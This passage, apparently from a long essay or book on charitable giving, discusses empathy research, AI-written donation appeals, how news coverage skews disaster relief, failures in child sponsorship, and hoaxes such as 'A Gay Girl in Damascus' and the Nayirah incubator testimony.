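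The result has not held up well. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) tried to replicate it with 792 people and found no benefit from reading a literary passage. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) also failed to replicate it when they repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including this one. Reading fiction may still help a little. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) pooled 14 experiments and found an average gain of about 0.15 standard deviations, and a larger analysis by Lena Wimmer and colleagues (2024) put the average benefit for thinking skills, including empathy, at about 0.14. With a gain of 0.15, the average fiction reader would score higher than about 56% of people who hadn't read any, instead of 50%.

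It is unclear how much this would help a donor. Someone good at reading eyes in photographs may notice that Samira looks worried, but the accuracy condition concerns how often she eats and what her neighbours have, which they can't learn from a novel. Novels can also give readers false ideas about real people. Friend's example is *Gone with the Wind*, which encourages its audience to laugh at Prissy, a character based on racist stereotypes. A reader who reacts to real people the same way will understand them less well than before.

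### Appeals that an AI system wrote or voiced

A language model can write a charity appeal without having met anyone in need. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested how well such appeals work in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to six real cancer research charities, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest, but participants didn't know which were which.

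In the first experiment, the human writers were students with training in behavioural science. The average post by the model received 14.2% of the bonus, and the average human post received 12.7%. In the second, the researchers recruited 164 members of the public, who wrote some of their posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. The model's posts received 13.3% and the human posts 10.5%. These differences were less than a third of a cent per post, and the human writers weren't professional fundraisers. Participants also rated the model's posts as more persuasive, but much less so when the model had aimed them at someone of a different age, sex, politics and religion.

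The human writers in Caffier and colleagues' study could look up the charities online, but like the AI, they were passing on second-hand information. An AI-written post about a real charity, like a student's post, can be a link in one of Kripke's chains and so meet the existence condition. Money that people give because of either post goes to the charity.

These participants had no reason to think about who had written the posts. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues told people whether a human or an AI fundraiser was making the appeal. Chicago Booth's *Who’s asking?*, an article from Talhelm's business school, describes the first of their three studies, in which 345 people read about a seriously ill girl and decided how many of 100 tokens to give her. The researchers later turned the tokens into real money. The story was either in the first person ("I") or in the third ("she"). Average gifts were:

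| | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 | 74.7 |

Talhelm had expected people to find it strange for an AI to use the first person. He now thinks it may combine the intimacy of a personal story with the trust that people place in computers, since participants were more suspicious that human fundraisers were trying to manipulate them. Readers may also take the "I" in an ill child's story to be the girl speaking for herself, not the machine. In the second study, about a student whose parents had died, differences in giving were linked to sympathy, not to how credible the fundraiser seemed. In the third, with 663 people, the pattern disappeared when the appeal was for an anonymous group instead of a named person.

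Gifts ranged from 45 tokens to 75 because people were responding to the narrator and the grammar, not to any fact about a real child, since the sick girl was fictional. Talhelm's team also tested AI messages presented as human-written, and these raised less than messages whose origin was disclosed.

The composite Samira at least had a real girl's photograph, but some charities have used AI to generate pictures of people who don't exist. Luis Arango and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, found that people were less willing to donate when they knew that the picture in an appeal was AI-generated. The children the charity helps are just as hungry whichever picture it uses, so donors who give less for this reason are letting doubts about the face affect real children. But they may also be sensibly concluding that a charity willing to invent a face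 might invent other things too.

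## Data on news coverage, donations and need

Outside the experiments described so far, editors rather than researchers decide what people read, and few people will send money after a flood that no newspaper or broadcaster has mentioned. Several researchers have compared records of coverage, relief and donations with the number of people each disaster killed or left in need.

### Competing news and American disaster relief

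In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine school shooting, a student at a high school near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. The American television networks covered the Atlanta shooting at length and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a similar storm had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered that one, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which entitled the victims to US relief. He made no declaration in 1999, and the victims of that storm got no US relief.

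Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters that occurred in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19% of them, and the main networks covered about 10% on the evening news.

Television coverage and disaster relief would be correlated even if coverage had no influence on relief, so a correlation alone can't show that it does. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, and no database records everything that makes a disaster severe. Officials who want to send help may also alert journalists. For example, influential politicians spoke about the crisis in Somalia before television networks began covering it, and before American troops went there in 1992.

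To isolate the effect of news coverage on relief, Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that affects coverage but has nothing to do with how bad a disaster is. They used the dates of the Olympic Games, which take up a lot of airtime, and a measure they called news pressure, the number of minutes a broadcast spends on its top three stories. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson, those stories took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme. The Olympics don't make a flood in Bangladesh any less severe, so if floods during the Games get less relief than similar floods at other times, the likely reason is that they got less television coverage.

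When the top three stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to make the news and 3 points less likely to get relief. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. Combining both measures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 points, but the standard error was 25 points, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

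That estimate applies only to disasters that would make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have prompted relief whatever else was on television, and many small floods would have prompted none. Across all disasters, the researchers thought the average effect of coverage was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

The effect can also be expressed in deaths. In one version of their model, each extra minute of news pressure lowers the chance of relief by 0.0078, and each unit of the natural logarithm of the death toll raises it by 0.0442, or about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in deaths. News pressure was 9.77 minutes higher at the busiest time in the data than at the quietest. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster at the busiest time therefore needed

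exp(0.0078 × 9.77 / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

times as many deaths. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many as one on an ordinary day.

Big news stories might also distract the officials who decide on relief, in which case television coverage wouldn't be the cause. Eisensee and Strömberg checked this by leaving out the one-third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure. The estimated effect of coverage was about the same, but much less precise. They also left out the four most political Olympics, and relief fell just as much during the remaining Games.

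The study doesn't show why coverage matters to officials. Viewers may have urged their representatives to help, or officials may have wanted credit for responding to a disaster that voters had heard about. If officials mainly wanted credit, relief could depend on coverage even if few viewers cared much about the victims.

### How many deaths make the news

The networks covered about a third of earthquakes and 30% of volcanic disasters, but only 4% of droughts and 3% of food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated how many people each type of disaster would have to kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one person, if the country, the time of year and the number of people affected were the same:

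| Type of disaster | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|
| Volcano | 1 |
| Earthquake | 2 |
| Fire | 12 |
| Storm | 280 |
| Flood | 674 |
| Landslide | 882 |
| Epidemic | 1,696 |
| Drought | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38,920 |

The last figure is very uncertain. The data included only 38 food shortages, and changing the estimate by one standard error would make the figure about five times larger or smaller. But the gap between earthquakes and droughts is very large, and it has a simple explanation. Andrew Natsios, who later ran the US Agency for International Development, wrote that slow disasters such as famines offer reporters fewer spectacular events. The drought in Samira's village destroyed one harvest over several months, and there was nothing new to film on any particular evening.

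Coverage also depended on location. To have the same chance of coverage as a disaster in Europe, a similar disaster had to kill 3 times as many people in South or Central America, 43 times as many in Asia, 45 times as many in Africa and 91 times as many in the Pacific.

Famines are among the natural disasters least likely to make the news. Even so, the economist Amartya Sen may be right that the media direct government help towards famines and away from everyday hunger because famines are more dramatic.

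Relief was spread more evenly than coverage. The US office sent relief to 30% of droughts and 21% of earthquakes, although the networks were about eight times as likely to cover an earthquake as a drought. Officials evidently had other ways to find out about droughts, which ordinary donors usually lack.

These figures come from American evening television, which far fewer people now rely on. However, Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage rose after disasters, but more after earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than after floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. It was also strongly related to the number of deaths.

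### Money for the dead

In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, a tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of television coverage by about 10 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in the number of survivors affected raised it by about 3 points. US officials gave both numbers about equal weight when they decided on relief.

Private donors seem to behave more like the networks. Evangelidis and Van den Bergh (2013), in *The number of fatalities drives disaster aid*, analysed donations after natural disasters and found that the amount depended on how many people had died, but not on how many survivors the disaster had affected. Participants in some of the laboratory experiments seemed indifferent to numbers, but these donors responded to the number of dead, whom their money could no longer help.

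The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Earthquake* describes an earthquake in Yunnan, in China, that killed seven people. It also flattened more than 40,000 homes, injured thousands of people and affected as many as 1.8 million. Suppose that another earthquake, in a city, kills 700 people in a few collapsed apartment blocks and leaves 4,000 families homeless. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that each flattened home in Yunnan housed one family, that donors give $2,000 for every death, and that a family tent costs $200:

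| | Yunnan | City |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 7 | 700 |
| Homeless families | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Donations | $14,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Tents the money could buy | 70 | 7,000 |
| Families left without a tent | 39,930 | 0 |

The city has enough money for 3,000 more tents than it needs. If the charity could move that $600,000 to Yunnan, it could shelter another 3,000 families without taking shelter from anyone in the city. The donors responded generously to a real disaster, but their donations were not in proportion to need.

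Real donations don't rise by a fixed sum per death, and a charity in the city could spend the extra money on rebuilding. The death toll is also some guide to what survivors need, since an earthquake that kills more people will often injure more and destroy more houses. A donor who knows nothing else might reasonably rely on it. Donation records don't show whether donors are using the death toll this way, are moved by the deaths themselves, or want to have given something after a terrible event.

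According to the Association for Psychological Science, Evangelidis and Van den Bergh think people rely on the death toll because it is easy to verify, even though it is a poor measure of what survivors need. The number of people "affected" is much vaguer. In the database that Eisensee and Strömberg used, it includes anyone who is injured, homeless or in need of immediate help with food, water or medical care, so readers who see that an earthquake has affected 1.8 million people can't tell how many are homeless.

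Evangelidis and Van den Bergh surveyed more than 900 people about invented disasters, varying the wording of the descriptions. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describing large numbers of people as "affected" didn't help participants grasp the scale of the need, but they were more willing to give when they read that many people were "homeless". So at least some of the neglect of survivors comes from how reports describe them, and journalists and charities could correct it by changing a word. However, the surveys measured willingness to give, and a clearer word might make less difference to actual donations.

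### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, a photographer took a picture of a small Syrian boy lying dead on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw it on social media, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages. The Turkish authorities and many newspapers called him Aylan Kurdi, although his name was Alan. On Kripke's account of names, readers who grieved for "Aylan" were still grieving for him.

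By then the war in Syria had lasted more than four years and killed an estimated 250,000 people. Monitoring groups had published the rising death toll throughout, with little public response. After the photograph appeared, Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose sharply. They fell over the following weeks but were still above their August level at the end of September.

The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees on 4 August, so its records include the weeks before the photograph as well as those after it. Leaving out single gifts of more than a million kronor, people gave these amounts:

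| | Average per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 |
| Second week after | 404,626 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 |

In the first week after the photograph, the daily total donated was about 55 times what it had been, and the number of gifts was more than 100 times higher. The average gift must therefore have shrunk by about half or more, so most of the increase came from many people giving small sums. By the sixth week, the daily total was no longer reliably different from the week before the photograph. Donations rose and fell with the attention even though the need hardly changed, as the number of Syrians seeking asylum in Sweden stayed high throughout.

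Some of the help lasted. In August, 106 people had signed up to give every month, and in September 1,061 did. Almost all of them were still giving in January 2016. A monthly payment continues until the donor cancels it, so refugees could still receive money in December from someone who had signed up after seeing the photograph but now barely thought of Syria.

The money could not help Alan, but donors moved by one child helped other people in a similar situation. Their response resembles the extension of concern that Mengzi urged on King Xuan. It did little to stop further deaths at sea. Boat disasters killed 2,510 refugees between January and May 2016, and Alan's father said that his son had "died for nothing".

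Donations in Sweden rose 55-fold, but the figures can't separate the effect of the photograph from that of the news stories and appeals that came with it. The case is also famous because so many people responded. Other distressing pictures of refugee children appeared before and after it, and most raised far less. This one case therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which showing an identified child made little or no difference, and it doesn't show how much a charity would gain by putting a child's face on its next letter.

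### Surplus blood and earmarked money

A strong public response can also provide more help than anyone can use. Loewenstein and Small, in *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, compare sympathy to the scarecrow in *The Wizard of Oz*, who lacks a brain, and careful thought to the tin man, who lacks a heart. They think aid works best when thought directs sympathy towards those who need help most, but that this rarely happens.

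After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans gave so much blood that blood banks had to destroy a large surplus. The donors cared about real victims but wrongly believed that the attacks had increased the demand for blood, so much of what they gave helped nobody.

Donated money lasts longer than donated blood, and a charity can usually send it elsewhere unless the donor has earmarked it for a particular cause. If the donors in the earlier example had earmarked their $1.4 million for the city, the charity couldn't have sent the spare $600,000 to Yunnan. Loewenstein and Small suggest that the large volume of donations after the 2004 tsunami, much of it earmarked, may have reduced giving to people whom an earthquake left destitute in Pakistan the following year. They give no figures, and the tsunami donations alone can't show how much Pakistan would otherwise have received.

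Donors have good reason to earmark money, since an earmark stops the charity from spending a gift for Samira's village in another district. But it also fixes the destination before anyone knows how much other people will give or where the next disaster will be. A donor who wants the money to go wherever people are hungriest would do better to let a competent charity decide.

Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" in the news and found the opposite. The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Covering an earthquake in Peru, for example, may make editors more interested in other earthquakes. But three days is a short time, and the study measured broadcasts rather than donations. Donors who have already given may still feel that they have done their share.

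### Crises with few articles

Each year the aid charity CARE lists the humanitarian crises that got the least attention. CARE (2026) started its latest ranking with 43 crises, each affecting at least a million people. The monitoring service Meltwater searched about 345,000 online news outlets for articles in Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish published between January and September 2025. It found five million articles about the 43 crises.

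CARE's *Crisis Report* (2026) lists 1,908,112 articles about the West Bank and Gaza, 38% of the total. Syria, Venezuela, Ukraine and Afghanistan each had between 246,000 and 289,000. The Central African Republic had the fewest, 1,532, although 2.4 million people there needed help. The country has appeared in every edition since the first in 2016. Namibia had 2,379 articles and Zambia 2,980. The ten least-covered crises, eight of them in Africa, affected about 43 million people and together had about 40,000 articles, less than 1% of the total.

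Coverage is partly related to need, however. The UN's largest appeal for 2027 is for the Palestinian territories, and those for Syria and Ukraine are also near the top, according to allAfrica (2026). Sudan has the second-largest appeal, at $3.3 billion, but was not among CARE's five most-covered crises. Even where need is great, the differences in coverage are out of proportion to it. The UN plans to help about three million people in the Palestinian territories in 2027. Based on that number, the territories had roughly a thousand times as many articles per person as the Central African Republic.

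The search also missed coverage in Portuguese, the official language of Angola, which came seventh from last. Many articles about Gaza cover the war and its diplomacy but include little about what people there need. Low coverage can also mean that things are improving. In Namibia, where drought had left 1.3 million people short of food, more rain and better harvests eased the crisis during 2025.

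CARE argues that money often doesn't arrive when a crisis gets little news coverage. Its article counts can't prove this, because a long conflict in a place where other countries have few interests may attract little coverage and little money without either causing the other. For the same reason, Eisensee and Strömberg couldn't just compare covered and uncovered disasters.

### Funding for United Nations appeals

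Each December, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, publishes an estimate of how many people will need aid in the coming year and how much it would cost to help them. Africanews' *Global humanitarian crisis worsens, UN seeks $23 Billion for 2026* (2025) quotes the office's head, Tom Fletcher, as saying that the 2025 appeal had raised $12 billion. Funding had fallen to its lowest level in a decade. According to Bahgat's *UN sets 2026 aid appeal below 1% of global arms spending* (2025), the UN was cutting its request by more than half, to $23 billion, so it must have asked for more than $46 billion in 2025 and received about a quarter of that.

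OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) lists 239 million people in need. The office aimed to help 135 million of them for $33 billion. It gave priority to 87 million, whose aid would cost $23 billion of that total.

By 7 December 2026, donors had funded about 71% of the 2026 appeal, according to Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion as Ebola, El Niño* (2026). Much of the increase from a quarter in 2025 comes from the UN asking for less. The $12 billion donors gave in 2025 would have been 36% of a $33 billion appeal, or 52% of a $23 billion one. Since 71% is higher than either, donors probably also gave more in 2026. But if the UN lowers its target, the funded share can rise without more people getting help.

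Some agencies did much worse than the appeal as a whole. The UN refugee agency had raised only $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it wanted for 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027*, 2026). It cut its request for 2027 even though the number of displaced people was close to a record.

Aid workers reached 95 million people under the 2026 plan, but 31 million people in severe need got nothing because of underfunding and lack of access. More donations would not have helped the people aid workers couldn't reach. For 2027, OCHA is asking for $37 billion to help 148 million people. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) reports OCHA's estimate that 234 million people need emergency aid, so even a fully funded plan would leave out 86 million.

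These totals are a poor measure of how much ordinary people care. The Center for Global Development's *Even With Reform, Humanitarian Assistance Needs More US Finance* attributes the collapse in 2025 to cuts led by the United States and the European Union. Germany cut its emergency aid budget by 53%, and Britain announced that it would reduce overseas aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Germans and Britons may have cared as much about distant strangers as they had the year before, since governments cut aid for many reasons and most citizens never see the aid budget or the people it would have fed.

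### People whom nobody counted

All these comparisons need a figure for how many people were in need, and somebody has to collect it. The database that Eisensee and Strömberg used includes a disaster only if reports give at least 10 people killed or 100 affected, or if there was a state of emergency or a call for international help. Even among the disasters it included, 29% had no usable death toll and 23% had no usable number of people affected. (The researchers treated zeros as missing.)

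Figures on how many people needed help are more likely to be missing for disasters that attracted no relief, because relief workers often collect them. The US aid agency was one of the main sources. If television doesn't cover a flood, officials may send nobody, and a researcher may later find no figure for the harm this did. The comparisons could then make help look better matched to need than it was.

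Larger counts have limits too. CARE considers only crises that affect at least a million people, so even a severe disaster affecting 900,000 can't appear on its list of neglected crises. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *2026 millions in need will not get aid unless global solidarity revived* notes that the method for calculating how many people need aid has changed since the 2025 overview. A lower total than in earlier years therefore doesn't by itself mean that fewer people are hungry.

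Fifty hungry households like those in Samira's village contain more than 100 people, which is enough for an entry in the disaster database, but somebody would have to report them first.

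## Cases of sponsored, misdescribed and invented people

Even when someone reports on a hungry household, readers usually have to take the reporter's word for it. Donors have paid for years to support children who had died, and campaigners have demanded the release of a prisoner who never existed. Both groups learned the truth only because someone else checked.

### Sponsored children in Mali and Mozambique

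In child sponsorship, a donor pays a charity monthly in the name of one child, and usually gets the child's photograph and letters in return. In 1995, reporters and editors at the Chicago Tribune sponsored twelve children through four large charities: Save the Children, Childreach, Children International and the Christian Children's Fund. They gave their own names but didn't mention the newspaper. Two years later, several reporters went to find the children. *The Miracle Merchants* (Zielinski, Jackson and colleagues, 1998) describes what they found.

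Lisa Anderson had sponsored Korotoumou Kone, a girl in Mali, through Save the Children. When Anderson arrived in Mali, she learned that Korotoumou had been dead for nearly two years. According to Stehle (1998), in *'Chicago Tribune': Failures of Child Sponsorships*, the girl had died three months after the sponsorship began, and the charity had never told Anderson.

Save the Children called the error unprecedented. The Tribune then heard about the Dixons, a family in Washington State who kept a photograph of a Malian boy, Abdoul Kone, on their refrigerator. After Abdoul died, they went on sponsoring him for nearly four years before anyone told them, and they kept receiving messages in his name. The charity investigated its work in Mali and found at least 24 sponsors who had sent money for dead children.

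Abdoul had been a real boy, so the Dixons' concern was for a real person. But they wanted him to eat well and go to school, and after his death nobody could help him do either. The letters made things worse because they seemed to prove he was alive. In Mozambique, a village teacher told the Tribune that he wrote most of the letters sponsors received from children in his class, sometimes without talking to the children first. A Save the Children worker paid him $5 to $10 a month for it.

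Childreach had gone further in its advertising. Its marketing director acknowledged that for some appeals staff had combined the lives of many children into one story, picked the photographs at random from the archive, and made up the names. The invented charity that put Samira together from four children did much the same thing.

Most of the sponsored children the reporters found were alive but had received little. According to a summary by IRE (1998), an association of investigative journalists, some children got soap, cheap cooking pots or clothes that didn't fit, several got almost nothing, and several didn't know they had a sponsor.

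The charities replied that they pooled the money for projects such as water supplies and clinics, and that donors understood this. A Save the Children spokesman told Christianity Today's *Nonprofits* (1998) that the charity wanted individual sponsors for individual children, although the money didn't go directly to the child. Even so, donors who wanted to help the girl in the photograph had been misled. Neither the visits to twelve children nor the charities' own evidence could show whether the projects worked. When the Tribune asked for evidence, the charities gave examples of better vaccination and nutrition in particular places, but had none that the countries where they worked had improved much more than others.

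### Compassion International in six countries

Fifteen years later, *Does International Child Sponsorship Work?* (Wydick, Glewwe and Rutledge, 2013) provided much better evidence about a different charity, Compassion International. Compassion spends sponsors' money on the sponsored children themselves. It pays for school fees, uniforms, meals and health care, and runs an after-school programme that takes up at least eight hours a week. The researchers collected data on 10,144 people in Bolivia, Guatemala, India, Kenya, the Philippines and Uganda, 1,860 of whom had been sponsored as children.

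The researchers made use of an age limit. When Compassion started work in a village, it accepted only children aged twelve or under (eleven in two of the countries), so older brothers and sisters were excluded by their age. Comparing sponsored children with their neighbours would have been misleading, because staff were supposed to choose the neediest families and parents may have put forward their brightest child.

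In families that took part, children young enough to qualify went on to complete 1.47 more years of school than those who were too old. Schooling was improving anyway, however, and in other families in the same villages the younger group completed 0.89 more years. The additional gain was therefore 0.58 years. Since being young enough raised a child's chance of sponsorship by only 43.6 percentage points, the gain for each child actually sponsored was about

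(1.47 − 0.89) / 0.436 ≈ 1.33 years.

After adjusting for family background and other differences, the researchers estimated that sponsorship added between 1.03 and 1.46 years of schooling to the ten or so that unsponsored children completed. The share who finished secondary school rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, from 45%. As adults, sponsored children were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to have a steady salary and about 6.5 points more likely to have a white-collar job, often as a teacher.

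Wydick, Glewwe and Rutledge (2014), in *Does Child Sponsorship Pay Off in Adulthood?*, estimated that sponsorship added $13 to $19 to an average monthly income of $75, mainly because more people had paid work. Compassion was charging $38 a month when the first study came out, so the average sponsorship of 9.3 years would cost about $4,200 at that price. An extra $16 a month would take 22 years to add up to as much. But schooling is worth having for other reasons, and a few children received surgery that their families could never have afforded.

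The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and it relies on the gap between older and younger children being the same in both groups of families without sponsorship. It also doesn't contradict the Tribune, which hadn't sponsored anyone through Compassion. Wydick and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to charities such as Save the Children that spend the money on whole villages. RMIT's *Evaluating World Vision's Child Sponsorship Programs* describes an evaluation in five countries that did find benefits for children and communities, though World Vision was a partner in the research.

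The researchers also checked, incidentally, whether the children had existed. They sent local assistants to look for the families on Compassion's old enrolment lists, and the assistants found 93.5% of them, including close to 99% in Uganda, Guatemala and Kenya. For these sponsors, all three conditions seem to have held fairly well. The personal relationship apparently mattered much less to the children than to the sponsors. More than a quarter of the children had never received a letter from their sponsor, and when the researchers asked what had helped most, 38.5% named support for their education and 0.8% named their sponsor's gifts.

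### What sponsors did next

Few donors withdrew after the Tribune's articles. By mid-April 1998, a month after the series began, Save the Children had taken 257 calls about it and lost 93 sponsorships. The charity reprimanded workers in Mali and began requiring staff to tell sponsors within two days when a child died.

It and its competitors were slower to give up the idea of one donor for each child. Ken Waters, who had handled public relations for World Vision, told Christianity Today that a sponsorship charity that presented itself as a development agency could lose half its income within two or three years. World Vision had once invited people to sponsor a community instead, and they "just did not respond". This is one man's recollection, but it is useful alongside the experiments in which naming a victim made little difference. A name may help to keep someone paying every month for nine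 years even if it adds almost nothing to a single gift of a few dollars.

Save the Children has since ended sponsorship, in January 2026 according to *Making cents of charity* (Rideout, 2026). Save the Children's *Child Sponsorship* explains that children were disappointed when they had no sponsor or their sponsor never wrote, and that the programme couldn't easily follow families displaced by war or extreme weather. The charity is moving existing sponsors to a general monthly gift unless they object. Those who stay may care about poor children in general, or may not have got round to cancelling.

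### A Gay Girl in Damascus

In the spring of 2011, as protests spread across Syria, readers abroad began following a blog called "A Gay Girl in Damascus". Its author, Amina Arraf, described everyday life as a lesbian in Syria. On 6 June a cousin posted that the security services had seized her. Readers campaigned for her release, and the US State Department joined the effort (Goldberg, 2011, *Taken in by ‘Gay Girl’*).

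Daily Maverick lists the difficulties that the people trying to help her soon ran into. Amina had claimed to be both a Syrian and an American citizen, but the US embassy had no record of her. Syrian activists disputed details in her posts. Some people had exchanged emails with her for up to five years, but nobody who had met her came forward. The photographs on her Facebook page were of Jelena Lecic, a Croatian woman living in London.

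Ali Abunimah and Benjamin Doherty of the website Electronic Intifada then published evidence linking the blog to Tom MacMaster, a 40-year-old American student at Edinburgh University. On 12 June, six days after the supposed arrest, he admitted writing all of it.

MacMaster apologized but maintained that he had harmed nobody. In a statement that +972 Magazine reproduced, he wrote that the facts were true even if the narrative voice was fictional. Al-Bab's *‘Gay Girl’ unmasked as a hoax* (2011), by a blogger who had believed in Amina, accepts that the posts didn't mislead readers about conditions in Syria. It objects that MacMaster made those conditions harder to believe in by passing fiction off as fact. If he had called the blog a novel, it might still have led some readers to help real gay people in Damascus.

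People campaigned to free Amina, who did not exist, while Syrian security forces were holding many real people. The Committee to Protect Journalists explains in *Beyond the Amina hoax* that it investigates whenever it hears that a blogger has been detained, and that it had already contacted Syrians who followed the blog. Any search for Amina left its staff less time to help the real detainees.

Readers' reactions to the confession show how attached they had become to Amina. *"Gay Girl in Damascus" comes out as Tom MacMaster, Istanbul* (+972 Magazine, 2011) expresses relief above all, because no young woman called Amina was being tormented in a Syrian prison. The relief was for Amina alone, since real gay Syrians were in as much danger as before.

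Liz Henry, who had doubted the blog early on, exchanged long emails with its author for several days. In Bookmaniac's *Chasing Amina* (2011), she explained that she had kept writing out of concern for whoever was behind the hoax. Her concern was for a real person, since somebody was answering the emails, but she could describe him only as the person writing to her.

### Nayirah and the incubators

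Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In October, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl told the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, a group of members of the US Congress, that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of hospital incubators and leave them on the floor to die. She wept as she spoke. The caucus introduced her only as Nayirah, supposedly to protect relatives still in Kuwait.

President Bush cited the incident as proof that war was necessary, according to MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992), and Amnesty International reported that more than 300 babies had died in this way. Amnesty's witnesses presumably included Nayirah too, so anyone who knew about both accounts could have mistaken one for confirmation of the other. A passage about those witnesses, quoted in Angry Arab (2017), describes a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl as having seen soldiers dump 15 babies on a hospital floor.

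Some people doubted the story before the war. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1991), published as the bombing of Iraq began, noted that a major Los Angeles hospital had only 13 incubators and asked whether any hospital in Kuwait could have had enough for so many babies. It added that the director of Middle East Watch, a human-rights group, had just given Congress detailed evidence of Iraqi abuses in Kuwait without mentioning the babies.

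After the war, investigators questioned hospital staff in Kuwait and found no reliable evidence for the story. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. A group called Citizens for a Free Kuwait, which MERIP describes as a front for the country's ruling family, had paid for the campaign. According to Rampton's *H&K's Baby Incubator Story Still Debated*, the public-relations firm Hill and Knowlton had produced her as a witness on the group's behalf. The organizers had kept her parentage from the caucus's audience. It didn't prove that she was lying, but it was a strong reason to want a second witness.

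Unlike Amina, the people of Kuwait were real, and Iraqi soldiers were abusing them. Americans who pitied them were right about the abuse but wrong about the babies. Their concern failed the accuracy condition to the extent that it depended on the incubator story, because they would have heard that story and felt the same horror however the soldiers had behaved in the hospitals.

The effect is harder to judge. The war drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, so the Kuwaitis got the help Nayirah had asked for. It also killed many Iraqis, whom her testimony gave Congress no reason to consider. Nobody can say how much she increased support for the war, since Americans had several other reasons to support it. The deception also hurt people with true stories to tell, because audiences who remember Nayirah may doubt the next girl who reports an atrocity.

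### Pictures of people who don't exist

The Dixons' photograph was of a real boy, but an aid organization can now generate a similar picture of a child who doesn't exist in seconds. Down (2025) reported in the Guardian article *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies* that generated pictures of extreme poverty and of survivors of sexual violence were flooding stock photo sites, and that leading health charities were increasingly using such images. One generated picture, mentioned by DESIblitz, shows an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. Nobody knows how common generated pictures are in appeals.

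The phrase "poverty porn 2.0" comes from *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025), a comment in a medical journal. "Poverty porn" is an older term for pictures that use people's suffering to raise money.

Organizations that use generated pictures can defend them on grounds of privacy, since a generated face exposes no one. A photograph of a rape survivor could put her in danger if her neighbours recognized her, and a hungry six-year-old can't meaningfully agree to appear on a poster. Arsenii Alenichev, the lead author of the comment, thinks organizations like these pictures because they are cheap and spare them from having to "bother with consent and everything". Both explanations could be true of the same charity. Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI* accepts that cuts to aid budgets might justify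 using AI, but criticizes the campaigns for going back to old stereotypes.

Privacy is a good reason not to show a survivor's face, but a drawing, an actor or a picture taken from behind would protect her just as well as a realistic generated picture. Viewers know that a drawing of a hungry child may be imagined, but they tend to treat a photograph as evidence that the photographer met one. A realistic generated picture looks like the same evidence, even though nobody had to meet a hungry child to make it.

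Generated pictures can also mislead viewers about the people a charity helps. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* describes what happened when Alenichev asked an image generator for Black African doctors helping poor, sick white children. At first the generator failed to produce this picture. A more complicated request worked, but in later versions the doctor was white and the children were Black. The generator had learned from existing pictures, in which white people usually do the helping. A charity that asks it for "a village in a drought" is likely to get the usual cracked earth and empty bowls, even if the actual village has green fields and a broken pump.

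As with the composite Samira, the money can still buy food for real people, though some donors give less when they know a picture is generated.

Critics disagree about who should act. *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, in The Independent, calls on charities to refuse generated stock images so that the market for them disappears. The blog redasaki.me blames the organizations more than the software, naming the World Health Organization, Plan International and the United Nations. According to Particle's *AI ‘Poverty Porn’ Spreads From Stock Sites to Aid Campaigns*, a machine-written news summary, the stock sites regard themselves as marketplaces. The summary also reports that the UN has removed a video that mixed real footage with generated re-enactments of sexual violence.

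### How the truth came out

| | Who existed | Condition that failed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korotoumou Kone | A girl who died three months into the sponsorship | Existence, after her death | A sponsor's visit |
| Sponsored children who got almost nothing | The children | Effect, for those children | Visits |
| Amina Arraf | No one | Existence | Embassy records, and photographs of another woman |
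| The babies in the incubators | Nayirah and the people of occupied Kuwait | Accuracy | Interviews in hospitals, and a check on the witness |
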